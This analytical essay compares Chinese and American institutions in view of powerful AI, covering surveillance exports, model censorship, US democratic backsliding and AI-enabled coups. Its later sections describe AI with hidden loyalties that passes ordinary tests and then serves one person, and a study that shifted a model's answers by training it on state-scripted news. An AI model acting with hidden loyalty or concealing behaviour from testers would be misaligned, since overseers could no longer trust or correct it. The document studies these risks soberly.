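A later study by the same economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese exporters made 250 of them and American exporters 215, but their customers differed. Among the hundred largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones.

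Some of this difference may only reflect wealth and existing trade, so the economists compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genetic products. Measured this way, an autocracy or weak democracy was about 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from China. For American surveillance AI, the difference was close to zero. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to weaken around the time of these purchases.

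Anthropic goes further, claiming that Chinese exports have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. The trade figures are consistent with that claim but don't prove it, because a government that is cracking down may both buy cameras and harass its opponents, even if the cameras make little difference. Beraja and colleagues also relied largely on deals that companies had announced, and American firms might not announce sales to embarrassing customers. But the results hardly changed when they left American exports out of the comparison with China.

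Exports matter here because, unlike repression inside China, they depend on which country is ahead. Foreign governments can choose their supplier, and a Chinese lead would give Chinese companies better products to offer them.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese law requires companies to censor their AI models. Rules in force since August 2023 ban content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or that harms the nation's image, and many services must pass a security assessment before the public can use them.

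Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody in 2017, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

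Part of the gap may come from training text, since censors have long removed political material from the Chinese internet. But Pan and Xu found that the origin of the model mattered more than the language of the question, which is the opposite of what we should see if training text were the whole explanation. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu think government rules are an important cause but acknowledge that their comparison can't prove it. Seven of their nine models date from 2023.

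Newer tests show that the censorship varies with language and that developers can undo some of it. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, found that answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that one DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model developers had derived from it answered that there was.

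American models have this problem too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, described research in the journal *Nature* that compared models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus, made by Anthropic, gave an answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 84% of the time. Chinese state media in the training data are a likely cause. When the researchers gave an older Meta model extra training on only 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were more favourable than those of the unmodified model nearly 80% of the time.

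Some American models also refuse to criticise foreign rulers. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, Oversight Board researchers asked ten models, most of them American, for flyers and poems attacking political leaders. Meta set up the board to review its content decisions. According to Osmonbekov, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with harsh speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump.

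An American lead therefore does not guarantee that people can get frank answers about China. But no American law requires these refusals, and two of the ten models, from Google and xAI, refused none of the requests. A company in China would break the law by removing its censorship. This legal difference matters more as Chinese models spread, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* noted that their use was rising rapidly worldwide.

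### Whether the party could change course

In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency itself has little power. Xi Jinping's authority comes from leading the Communist Party and commanding its armed forces, and neither post had a formal term limit. But the vote signalled the end of the custom, followed by the previous two leaders, of stepping down after about a decade. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 without an obvious successor.

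China's political system has reversed mistakes without elections before, contrary to the premise that nothing inside it could. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, other leaders arrested his closest allies within a month. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was undoing much of Mao's economic policy, and over the next decade China changed more than most democracies do in a decade.

But that correction had to wait for Mao's death, and it succeeded because other officials had power of their own, including the loyalty of troops. A leader who alone controlled powerful AI could use it to watch such officials constantly and leave them no troops to call on. Advances in medicine might also keep him alive much longer. Because the party has no settled way of choosing a successor, his death might set off a struggle over who controlled the AI, and the winner would have good reason to prevent anyone from challenging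 him in the same way.

A permanent dictatorship is more likely if Xi or a successor personally controls the AI than if the party controls it as an institution, because people within an institution can disagree. The concentration of power since 2018 has made personal control more likely.

### The argument from moral progress

Some people who favour an American lead don't expect life under a dominant Communist Party to be miserable. AI could make nearly everyone rich. A central planner with superintelligent help could probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the 1958 to 1962 campaign during which tens of millions of people starved. Repression might even ease, since rulers police speech largely because it can lead to revolt. If everyone knew that revolt was impossible, perhaps because small drones could disable any attacker, a ruler could safely let people talk.

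They also concede that the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans, terrible as it is, would count for little in a sum of welfare over trillions of future lives. This follows only if rights have no weight of their own. The Chinese Communist Party's record looks much worse to anyone who thinks rights matter in themselves.

On this view, a future under the Chinese Communist Party could be fairly good but would miss the best that people might achieve. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals. These changes often began with unpopular people arguing in public. Nobody knows which of today's practices will look as bad to later generations as slavery does now, so people need the freedom to defend strange ideas and live by them. A party that controls publishing, religion and association would allow less of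 that freedom.

The argument depends on how much better the best possible future is than a comfortable one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a comfortable future is worth 1 and the best possible future is worth 100. A pluralistic world has a 10% chance of reaching the best future, a world under the Chinese Communist Party has a 1% chance, and both are otherwise comfortable. The pluralistic world is then worth about 11 on average and the other about 2. If the best future is worth only 2, the averages are 1.10 and 1.01, and it hardly matters who is in charge. The 10% figure matters just as much, because an America that had lost its pluralism might do no better than China.

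Little in history supports the hope that secure rulers would loosen their control. North Korea's ruling family has held power since the 1940s and still punishes people for watching South Korean television. China's party was richer and stronger in 2015 than in 1985, yet it was tightening its control of lawyers, churches and universities. None of these rulers was completely safe, however, so their behavior is limited evidence of what a ruler with nothing to fear would do.

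Governments also control people they have no reason to fear. For 35 years the Chinese government restricted most couples to one child, or in much of the countryside two, and officials enforced this with fines, sterilisations and forced abortions. Parents were no threat to the party, but the government wanted a smaller population, even though the birth rate had already fallen by more than half during the 1970s. A ruler with AI enforcers could carry out such a plan more thoroughly, and letting people complain about it would do little good if their complaints could never change it.

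Moral progress isn't unique to the West, and the West's own record is mixed. European countries ran much of the Atlantic slave trade before they abolished it, and American farmers keep billions of animals in conditions that later generations may find appalling. Taiwan is a fairer comparison for mainland China, because it shares much of the mainland's culture but not its government. It became a democracy in the 1990s, and in 2019 it was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. This suggests that the obstacle on the mainland is the Communist Party's rule rather than Chinese values. If so, moral progress could resume if the party lost power, and the loss would be astronomical only if its rule were permanent.

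### China's record of development

A Chinese citizen might reply that over the past forty years the party has done more for ordinary people than the American government has. In the late 1970s the average income in China was lower than in sub-Saharan Africa. Since then, by the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million Chinese people have escaped extreme poverty, about three-quarters of the world total. The party did more than stop doing harm, because Chinese officials also had to get difficult reforms right. Russia gave up central planning too, in the 1990s, and its economy shrank dramatically.

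The party can also restrain big companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares, days before what would have been the largest stock-market launch in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised them in public. The next year they fined its sister company, Alibaba, $2.8 billion. One of Xi's stated aims is "common prosperity", a fairer sharing of wealth. If powerful AI left most people without paid work, they would need a government that could make the AI's owners share the profits, and Americans can't be sure theirs could do that.

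Ma's case also shows how little protection the party's critics have, however rich they are. Common prosperity remains mostly an aim, since China has no inheritance tax and hardly any tax on homes. During the decades of growth, the party needed its people to build the factories and pay the taxes, so the state grew stronger as they became healthier and better educated. If AI did most of the work, the party would have less reason to look after them, and if it broke its promise to share the wealth, they couldn't vote it out.

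It is doubtful that China's growth required the Communist Party, because Taiwan and South Korea grew about as fast as China later did, and their people are now more than twice as rich on average as people in mainland China. But both began that growth under dictatorships, so they don't show that a democracy would have done as well from the start. They were also much smaller than China and had American aid and protection. The party can still be credited with governing the economy well after 1978, but the comparison gives no reason to think that only a one-party state could have done so.

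The two countries are also evidence about how dictatorships end. In June 1987, as huge crowds protested in South Korea's cities, President Chun Doo-hwan prepared to send in the army. He had done so in Gwangju in 1980, and soldiers killed at least 160 civilians. This time American officials warned him against it, some of his officers had doubts, and he backed down. Within days his chosen successor accepted direct presidential elections. A ruler who could use machines instead of soldiers could have ignored the officers' doubts and, if he also had a decisive advantage over other countries, the American warning.

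### What this leaves open about the United States

For people in China, the case against the Chinese Communist Party is strong. The party has used crude AI against a whole people, better AI has probably helped its police prevent protests, and its leader faces fewer limits than he did a decade ago. But all this happened while China was not ahead of the United States in AI, so a Chinese lead would make the most difference to people outside China, unless it were decisive.

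None of this shows what an American government would do with the same technology. AI could replace American police and soldiers as well as Chinese ones, and a president who controlled it might no longer need their consent. The United States starts much further from permanent one-party rule, with real elections, independent courts and newspapers that criticize the president daily. The difference between the two countries is very large if these institutions would still restrain a president who had powerful AI, but if they would not, either government could use AI for the kind of repression seen in Xinjiang.

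## How far American democratic institutions have weakened

American democracy has weakened over the past ten years, but the United States is still far more democratic than China. The best-known democracy ratings support both statements but differ widely on how far the United States has fallen.

### The ratings

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks several thousand scholars and other country experts detailed questions, such as whether a government obeys court rulings it dislikes. Usually at least five experts rate a country on each question, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how strictly they rate. V-Dem combines the ratings into a Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers both elections and the limits on what those who win them may do.

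Freedom House, a Washington organisation that long got most of its money from the American government, rates 195 countries and 13 territories on a scale of 0 to 100. According to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), political rights count for up to 40 points and civil liberties for up to 60. Outside analysts score each country and territory, advisers check the scores, and analysts, advisers and staff agree on the published figure.

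Bright Line Watch, a project run by American political scientists, asks other political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) draws on a July survey that 568 of them answered. The surveys began in 2017, so there is no score from exactly ten years ago.

| Index | United States about ten years ago | United States now | China |
|---|---|---|---|
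| V-Dem, 0 to 1 | 0.80 or higher | 0.57 for 2025 | About 0.04 |
| Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), 0 to 100 | About 90 | 81 for 2025 | 9 |
| Bright Line Watch, 0 to 100 | Between 60 and 70 from 2017 to 2024 | 60 in July 2026 | – |

The Chinese scores are from the 2025 editions and had barely changed in several years. The older American figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), which compared several indices, and from Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026).

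The United States' score on V-Dem's democracy index fell 24% in one year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows* (2026) noted that the new score was the lowest since 1965, the year Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. Until then, several Southern states had kept most of their black citizens from voting.

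Freedom House took only three points off the American score for the same year, from 84 to 81. No other country it rates as free fell further, but the loss is less than 4%. The two organisations' scores differ partly because they measure different things. V-Dem's index gives great weight to checks on the executive, where its experts saw the worst damage. They rated the restraints imposed by Congress and the courts as the weakest in more than a century. Freedom House also scores many other freedoms, such as worship, travel and owning property, and most of these changed little in 2025.

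The gap with China remains large on both scales. V-Dem's experts have lowered the American score by at least 0.23 in ten years, but it is still 0.53 above China's. On Freedom House's scale, the American score has fallen by about nine points and is still 72 above China's. China's score fell by several points over the same decade, so that gap is almost as wide as it was in 2016. If the American scores kept falling at their 2025 rate, they would reach China's level in three years by V-Dem's figures and in 24 by Freedom House's. Nobody forecasts either, but the difference shows that the exact numbers are only a rough guide.

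A total score can also hide weak checks on the president, because it includes measures such as freedom of worship and travel. Someone deciding whether to trust an American president with powerful AI needs to know who could stop him from misusing it, so V-Dem's low ratings for Congress and the courts are more relevant than either organisation's total.

### Whether experts exaggerate

In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned the practice of measuring democracy by asking experts. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* used facts that anyone can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders get around term limits and how many journalists are in prison. These measures showed little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade, although expert ratings did. Little and Meng suggested that experts may have become gloomier and begun to judge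 the same conduct more harshly. Another possible explanation is that leaders had turned to subtler methods, but subtle cheating that works should still help ruling parties win, and the paper's simulations suggested that such methods alone could not explain the gap between the two kinds of measure.

Several scholars replied in the same journal. A group from V-Dem, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, argued that the countable facts cover only part of democracy and that there was no good evidence of experts growing harsher. Michael Miller argued that Little and Meng's approach works badly within democracies, where a government can weaken the courts and the press for years before it changes an election result. Researchers from Bright Line Watch looked for bias among their own experts. The experts who took part most often were no more pessimistic than the rest, and neither were those who also worked for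 V-Dem or those who posted about American democracy on Twitter. The researchers acknowledged that this was not a direct test.

Little and Meng studied the world average before Trump's second term, so their result doesn't establish what happened in the United States in 2025. A slow change of mood among experts would be unlikely to produce a 24% fall in one year, but dislike of Trump might, since American political scientists lean heavily to the left. However, Bright Line Watch's experts raised their rating from a low of 53 in April 2025 to 60 in July 2026, while Trump was still in office, so they were responding to something besides who was president.

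The predictions of Bright Line Watch's experts deserve less trust than their ratings. The group corrects the experts' forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026), its co-director Brendan Nyhan said the experts had widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the legitimacy of the November results, which didn't happen.

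Bright Line Watch has also drawn up a list of possible attacks on democracy, which is closer to what Little and Meng wanted. Each had published criteria, so that forecasters could bet on whether it would happen and judges could later decide whether it had. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 it was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had happened. The president had pardoned at least ten of his associates, the White House had directed agencies against at least three prominent critics, and a federal court had held part of the executive branch in contempt. But the 11 also included a former vice admiral's run for the House less than six months after leaving active service, so somebody still has to judge which events are serious.

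### Competitive authoritarianism

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who coined the term *competitive authoritarianism* in 2002, argue in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (2026) that the United States became a competitive authoritarian system during Trump's second term. They accuse the administration of using federal law enforcement and regulators to punish critics, universities, law firms and news organisations. They also say that Republicans redrew congressional districts across the country and that officials pressed companies for money. Using eleven criteria they had earlier applied to 35 other regimes, they judge the American case comparable to Hungary under Viktor Orbán and much milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s.

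The Trump administration's treatment of law firms shows how a government can do this without arresting anyone. In an October interview published by The New Republic, Way said the administration had punished firms merely for representing Democrats or people suing Trump. In the spring of 2025, Trump signed orders that barred some firms' lawyers from federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. A firm could lose most of its business before a court heard the case. Nine large firms made deals with the White House and promised nearly $1 billion worth of free legal work. Four others sued, and trial judges ruled for all four, but critics of the government still had fewer large firms to choose from.

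Other scholars accept most of these facts but reject the label. When Bright Line Watch asked its experts in July to choose among four descriptions of the United States, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks, which is roughly what Levitsky and Way describe. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, said in February that the United States had already become an "electoral autocracy", as KIOS's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026) reported. A month later, his institute's report classed it as an electoral democracy, three categories higher on the scale described in American Values' *US Democracy Is Backsliding, 3 Separate Reports Say*. The report covered 2025 and Lindberg was speaking about 2026, but so large a gap between the institute and its founder suggests that the line between democracy and autocracy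 is hard to draw.

Frances Lee, a political scientist at Princeton, has made the best case that the institutions are holding, because she published it before the midterm elections and said what would prove her wrong. She predicted in September that the president's party would lose seats as usual, that redrawn districts would not save it, and that most losers would accept defeat. All of this happened. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she said she had been too cautious.

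The difficulty of amending the US Constitution is another reason to expect the United States to hold out better than Hungary. In 2010 Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with little more than half of the votes, and then wrote a new constitution without needing support from other parties. To amend the Constitution, an American president would need the support of two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Kurt Weyland, who studies populist leaders, told KIOS that Trump had been like a "steamroller" in his first months but had since met much more opposition.

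The law professor Jonathan Turley defends some of the administration's aims. He told KIOS that news organisations and universities have a real problem with liberal bias, though he didn't think this justified all the methods. Even if he is right about the bias, a president who can punish institutions for their opinions has a power that the next president could use against other institutions.

The disagreement over the label is smaller than it looks. Levitsky and Way themselves expected the American system to remain competitive enough for the opposition to win, and thought the new regime unlikely to last. Orbán lost power in an election in 2026, after sixteen years. For the argument about AI, the label matters less than which people and institutions have stopped the president from doing what he wanted.

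### The Supreme Court

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress had allowed presidents to remove the commission's members only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court overturned that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Nine in ten of Bright Line Watch's experts thought the ruling was a threat to democracy. Its supporters reply that unelected officials should answer to an elected president.

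The Court has also ruled against Trump on matters he cared about a great deal. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six of the nine justices, including two of the three he had appointed, held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not allow him to impose tariffs. Trump then announced new tariffs under a different law, which limits them to 15% and to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The Court also ruled against his attempt to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board, upheld the citizenship of children born in the United States, and let states count postal ballots that arrive after election day.

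The Supreme Court has restrained the president, but slowly. It ruled against his emergency tariffs about a year after the first of them, and by then importers had paid well over $100 billion. In a contest where the leading country may be only months ahead, a president could do a great deal with powerful AI in a year.

The Supreme Court has resisted Trump most when he claimed powers that belong to Congress or the states, and deferred to him most on control of the executive branch. Any AI that the armed forces or the FBI used would belong to that branch. If Congress created an independent agency to supervise AI, modeled on the Federal Trade Commission, the president could probably now dismiss its leaders. The threat of prosecution would also do little to restrain a president, because the Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents are immune from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional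 powers, and presumptively immune for their other official acts.

### Whether the government obeys judges

Court rulings restrain a president only if his officials follow them. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government not to hand over a group of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador and to turn back any planes already carrying them, but the planes did not turn back. He later found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, but appeals judges stopped the proceedings. The government also sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador despite an earlier order forbidding it. In April the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate his release, and officials brought him back only in June, to face criminal charges.

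In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 court orders, across 74 cases, that immigration authorities had violated that month alone. Schiltz is a conservative appointed by President George W. Bush. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reported a survey in which federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors put the rule of law at its lowest level in at least a decade.

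The Trump administration has usually obeyed the Supreme Court but has delayed or evaded many lower-court orders. Judges can do little to make an unwilling president comply. The marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department, and the president can pardon anyone whom a federal court convicts of criminal contempt. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 45% chance that in 2027 or 2028 Trump or another official would direct law enforcement not to carry out a court order. Estimates from Bright Line Watch's experts, after correction for their pessimism, and from several AI forecasting systems ranged from 11% to 24%.

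### Congress

Congress has strong powers over the president but made little use of them in 2025. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, but small businesses and a group of states had to go to court to challenge Trump's tariffs. After Trump bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June without asking Congress for approval, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution requiring approval for further attacks. In August he cancelled $4.9 billion of foreign aid that Congress had already approved. He asked Congress for permission so late in the budget year that the money would expire before it had to answer.

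Congress could still force the president to act when members of his own party rebelled. In November 2025 the House voted 427 to 1 to make the Justice Department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump had opposed this for months, but he signed the bill. Most voters had heard of the scandal, however, and members of Congress would find it harder to take such an interest in a secret AI programme.

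The balance of power between Congress and the president will change in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts many investigations, including into the independence of the Justice Department, and a halt to the steady confirmation of Trump's judges. Democrats will also be able to withhold funding, since the government needs Congress to pass twelve spending bills a year. But Trump can veto any law that limits him, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Removing him would take two-thirds of the Senate, and the Democratic majority there will be well short of that.

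### The states and the press

American states run elections, have their own police and courts, and can sue the federal government. WAMC's *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Robert Shapiro, who thinks decentralised elections are a crucial guardrail because the Constitution provides for them. A president who wanted to falsify a national result would need the help of thousands of local officials, many from the other party.

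States have also limited Trump's use of soldiers at home. In December 2025 the Supreme Court sided with Illinois and refused to let him deploy the National Guard in Chicago while the case continued. He then withdrew Guard troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. But states could not keep out federal immigration agents, who shot and killed two American citizens in Minneapolis in January 2026. A governor can obstruct a president who needs local officials or the state's own troops much more easily than one who relies on federal staff. AI that let the federal government do more with its own staff would therefore weaken this restraint.

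Trump has put more pressure on the press than any recent president. In July 2025 Paramount, which owns CBS, paid $16 million to settle his lawsuit over an interview with Kamala Harris, and later that month the Federal Communications Commission approved the company's merger. In September the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action against Disney over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Disney's network ABC suspended Kimmel's show but brought it back within a week after a public outcry. Congress also ended federal funding for public broadcasting at Trump's request.

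None of this stopped reporting on the president, and voters could easily find criticism of him in 2026. The government has found it easiest to pressure companies that need its permission for something, while newspapers and small outlets have less to lose. Reporting on what happens inside the armed forces has become harder. In October 2025 most large news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new limits on their work. If the military began to use AI against Americans, reporters would depend even more on insiders willing to break the rules.

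### The 2026 midterm elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the most important test of American democracy since Trump's return to office. Before the vote, Trump issued orders on postal ballots, voter identification and proof of citizenship. The Justice Department sued states across the country for their voter lists, and sued California and Los Angeles County to block 20,000 ballots. Federal courts stopped all of these efforts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (2026). Federal agents did not appear at polling stations or seize ballots, though many Democrats had feared they would.

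Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reported that they took seven Senate seats from Republicans, including Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, and by the next morning had at least 54 of 100 seats in the Senate and 228 of 435 in the House. Sides and Lee add that turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century.

Republicans had redrawn districts to protect their House majority, and in some places this hurt them. To gain seats, a party has to move voters out of its safest districts so it can win others narrowly. That works in an ordinary year, but in a bad one the party can lose many of the narrow districts at once. North Carolina's Republicans had drawn a map meant to give them 11 of the state's 14 seats, but six days after the election it looked as if Democrats would win 10.

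Trump immediately said that he accepted the results, though he has since claimed again, without evidence, that Democrats cheated. Voters' trust in the elections depended partly on who won. The Los Angeles Times reported that the share of Democrats who thought the elections free and fair rose from 55% before the vote to 93% after it, while the share of Republicans fell from 55% to 46%. But Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, found that 81% of people who had voted for Republican candidates were confident that officials had counted their own votes accurately.

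The elections showed that voters can still take power away from a president's party, even after he has tried to change the rules. This is strong evidence that American elections had not become a formality, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a close election. Nyhan attributed the lack of election denial partly to the size of the Democratic victory, and said that people call such a result "too big to rig". After the 2020 presidential election, which was decided by a few tens of thousands of votes in three states, Trump tried to overturn the result and a crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol.

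Nyhan also thinks voters were rejecting Trump's handling of the economy and the war in Iran much more than his attacks on democracy. A president who had governed as he did, but with low prices and no war, might have kept Congress. The presidency was not up for election, so Trump still commands the armed forces and runs the federal agencies until January 2029.

### Inside the executive branch

Before 2025, civil servants, prosecutors and military officers also restrained presidents, because they could refuse an illegal order, slow down an improper one or warn Congress. In a July interview published in The New Republic's *Transcript* (2026), Donald Moynihan, who studies public administration, gave Trump nine out of ten, with ten the worst score, for gaining control of the bureaucracy. He thinks Trump's advisers had blamed their first-term failures mainly on officials. McFaul's *Democracy in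 America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026) is one of the more optimistic accounts of the midterms, but even it compares the dismissals in the armed forces, the FBI, and the State and Justice Departments with those of authoritarian governments.

The restraints that have worked best since 2025 are therefore those outside the executive branch, such as judges, state officials and voters. They have worked mainly against actions that people could see. Importers knew what tariffs they had paid, and election officials knew that the Justice Department wanted their lists. But someone whose messages an AI had read on the government's orders might never find out, and so couldn't ask a court to stop it. The officials who ran the system would be best placed to object, but they are the people Trump has found easiest to replace. A company could also refuse to help, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

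On the narrow question of who could stop a leader from secretly misusing AI, the United States is thus closer to China than the democracy scores suggest, but a considerable gap remains. An American official who wanted to expose such a programme would have an opposition party to tell, an independent court for protection and newspapers free to print the story, none of which a Chinese official would have. From January 2027, the American opposition will also be able to summon witnesses and withhold funding.

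How long this advantage lasts may depend on the presidential election in November 2028. In July Bright Line Watch's experts expected their rating of American democracy to rise from 60 to 72 by 2032 if a Democrat wins, or to 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement does. If a Republican with his endorsement wins, they expected it to fall to 49, the lowest rating since the surveys began. These experts tend to be too gloomy, but the wide range suggests that they think the damage is reversible and could also get much worse. Anthropic's scenarios assume that powerful AI will exist by 2028. If it does, Trump will probably still be in office when it arrives.

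## How AI could turn elected office into lasting rule

American presidents, like Chinese leaders, depend on people to enforce their decisions. A president who ignored an election or a court ruling would need enough soldiers, police officers and officials willing to help him, and some would refuse. If AI could do their work, their refusal could restrain him less, even if the Constitution did not change.

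### What refusal has prevented

South Korea came close to losing its democracy on the night of 3 December 2024, when its elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed the fence, and at about one in the morning 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag them out, which he didn't do. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI-controlled machines that obeyed such an order at once might have removed the lawmakers before they could vote.

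American officials stopped a president in a similar way in January 2021. Trump was considering Jeffrey Clark for acting attorney general because Clark was willing to tell Georgia that the Justice Department had serious concerns about its election result. The department's leaders told Trump they would resign together if he appointed Clark, and he backed down. He couldn't easily have run the department without them, and their resignations would have been a public scandal. The threat would have been weaker against a president whose AI could do the work of senior lawyers.

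Governments also depend on ordinary citizens. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* says democracy spread partly because industrial countries needed educated and capable citizens to stay competitive, and warns that AGI could reverse this. If most tax revenue came from a few data centres, a general strike would do a government much less harm.

AI might also restrain a leader better than people do. Soldiers often obey unlawful orders out of fear or because everyone around them is obeying. AI trained to refuse such orders would not face those pressures, and every copy would refuse. But if the training failed or someone had altered the model, all the copies would obey. Soldiers come closer to making separate decisions, and a few refusals can encourage others. With AI, the restraint would depend on the people who trained the model and on whether anyone else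 could check their work.

### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most detailed account of how someone might seize power with AI is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects, and even an established democracy would not be safe. The report identifies three conditions that would make a coup more likely.

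One route to lasting rule is AI that is loyal to a single leader. The head of a government or an army could replace much of his staff with AI that followed only his instructions. Human officials swear an oath to the Constitution, talk to reporters and worry about going to prison. AI would lack these restraints unless its makers had built in a substitute. A president could make the replacements openly by presenting them as a way to save money.

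AI could also have a hidden loyalty, serving one person while appearing to serve all its users. Ordinary tests might miss this, because the AI could behave normally until it was time to act for that person. Generals might then believe they commanded a system that actually obeyed someone else. This danger comes mainly from people inside AI companies, since politicians don't train models.

A few people might have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Davidson and colleagues worry that senior people in a company or government could use it for planning, persuasion and weapons design, building up power until they could stage a coup. Their opponents would have weaker AI and might not see what was happening. A company that kept its best model to itself for several months would create this exclusive access even if nobody there wanted power.

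In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson described three forms of AI-enabled coup: a takeover of the existing armed forces, a private group that builds its own armed force, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. The third is the most plausible in the United States. A takeover by force would require large numbers of military robots, which nobody has yet. A president already commands the executive branch and could start with software that reads people's messages, chooses whose taxes to audit and prepares prosecutions. He could also move in small steps and offer a legal argument for each.

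This argument concerns AI more powerful than today's, and no past coup resembles the scenario closely enough to give a reliable probability. But it explains why good institutions now are only partial evidence of how well leaders will be restrained later. If a restraint works because a leader needs people's cooperation, its past success is weak evidence that it will hold when the leader no longer needs them.

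### The domestic argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage over other great powers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it would also give the people who controlled it a decisive advantage over other Americans. Those in control might be a company, the leader of a government project or part of the security establishment. Congress and the courts have no army, so AI that could overpower China could presumably overpower them. Liberal democracy would then survive only if the few people in control were willing and able to preserve it.

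They add that racing would make this worse. A country in a race would develop the AI quickly and secretly, giving the public little chance to influence it. The AI would also need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order, and a race would leave little time to work out how to make it do so. Katzke and Futerman think liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive in the United States even if the country won the race.

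Presidents have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and have never used them to stay in power, but that record is only slightly reassuring about AI. Nuclear weapons are almost useless for governing. A president can't use them to read people's messages or replace a police force, and one who destroyed his own cities would have little left to rule. Powerful AI would be much better suited to controlling a population.

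A better reply is that the argument neglects the two countries' different starting points when it compares where they could end up. In the United States, rival companies and several parts of the government would probably each control some powerful AI at first. Anyone who wanted sole control would have to take it from them while judges, state governments and opponents in Congress could still resist. In China, Xi Jinping already leads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, so he could use powerful AI to make his rule permanent without overthrowing any institution.

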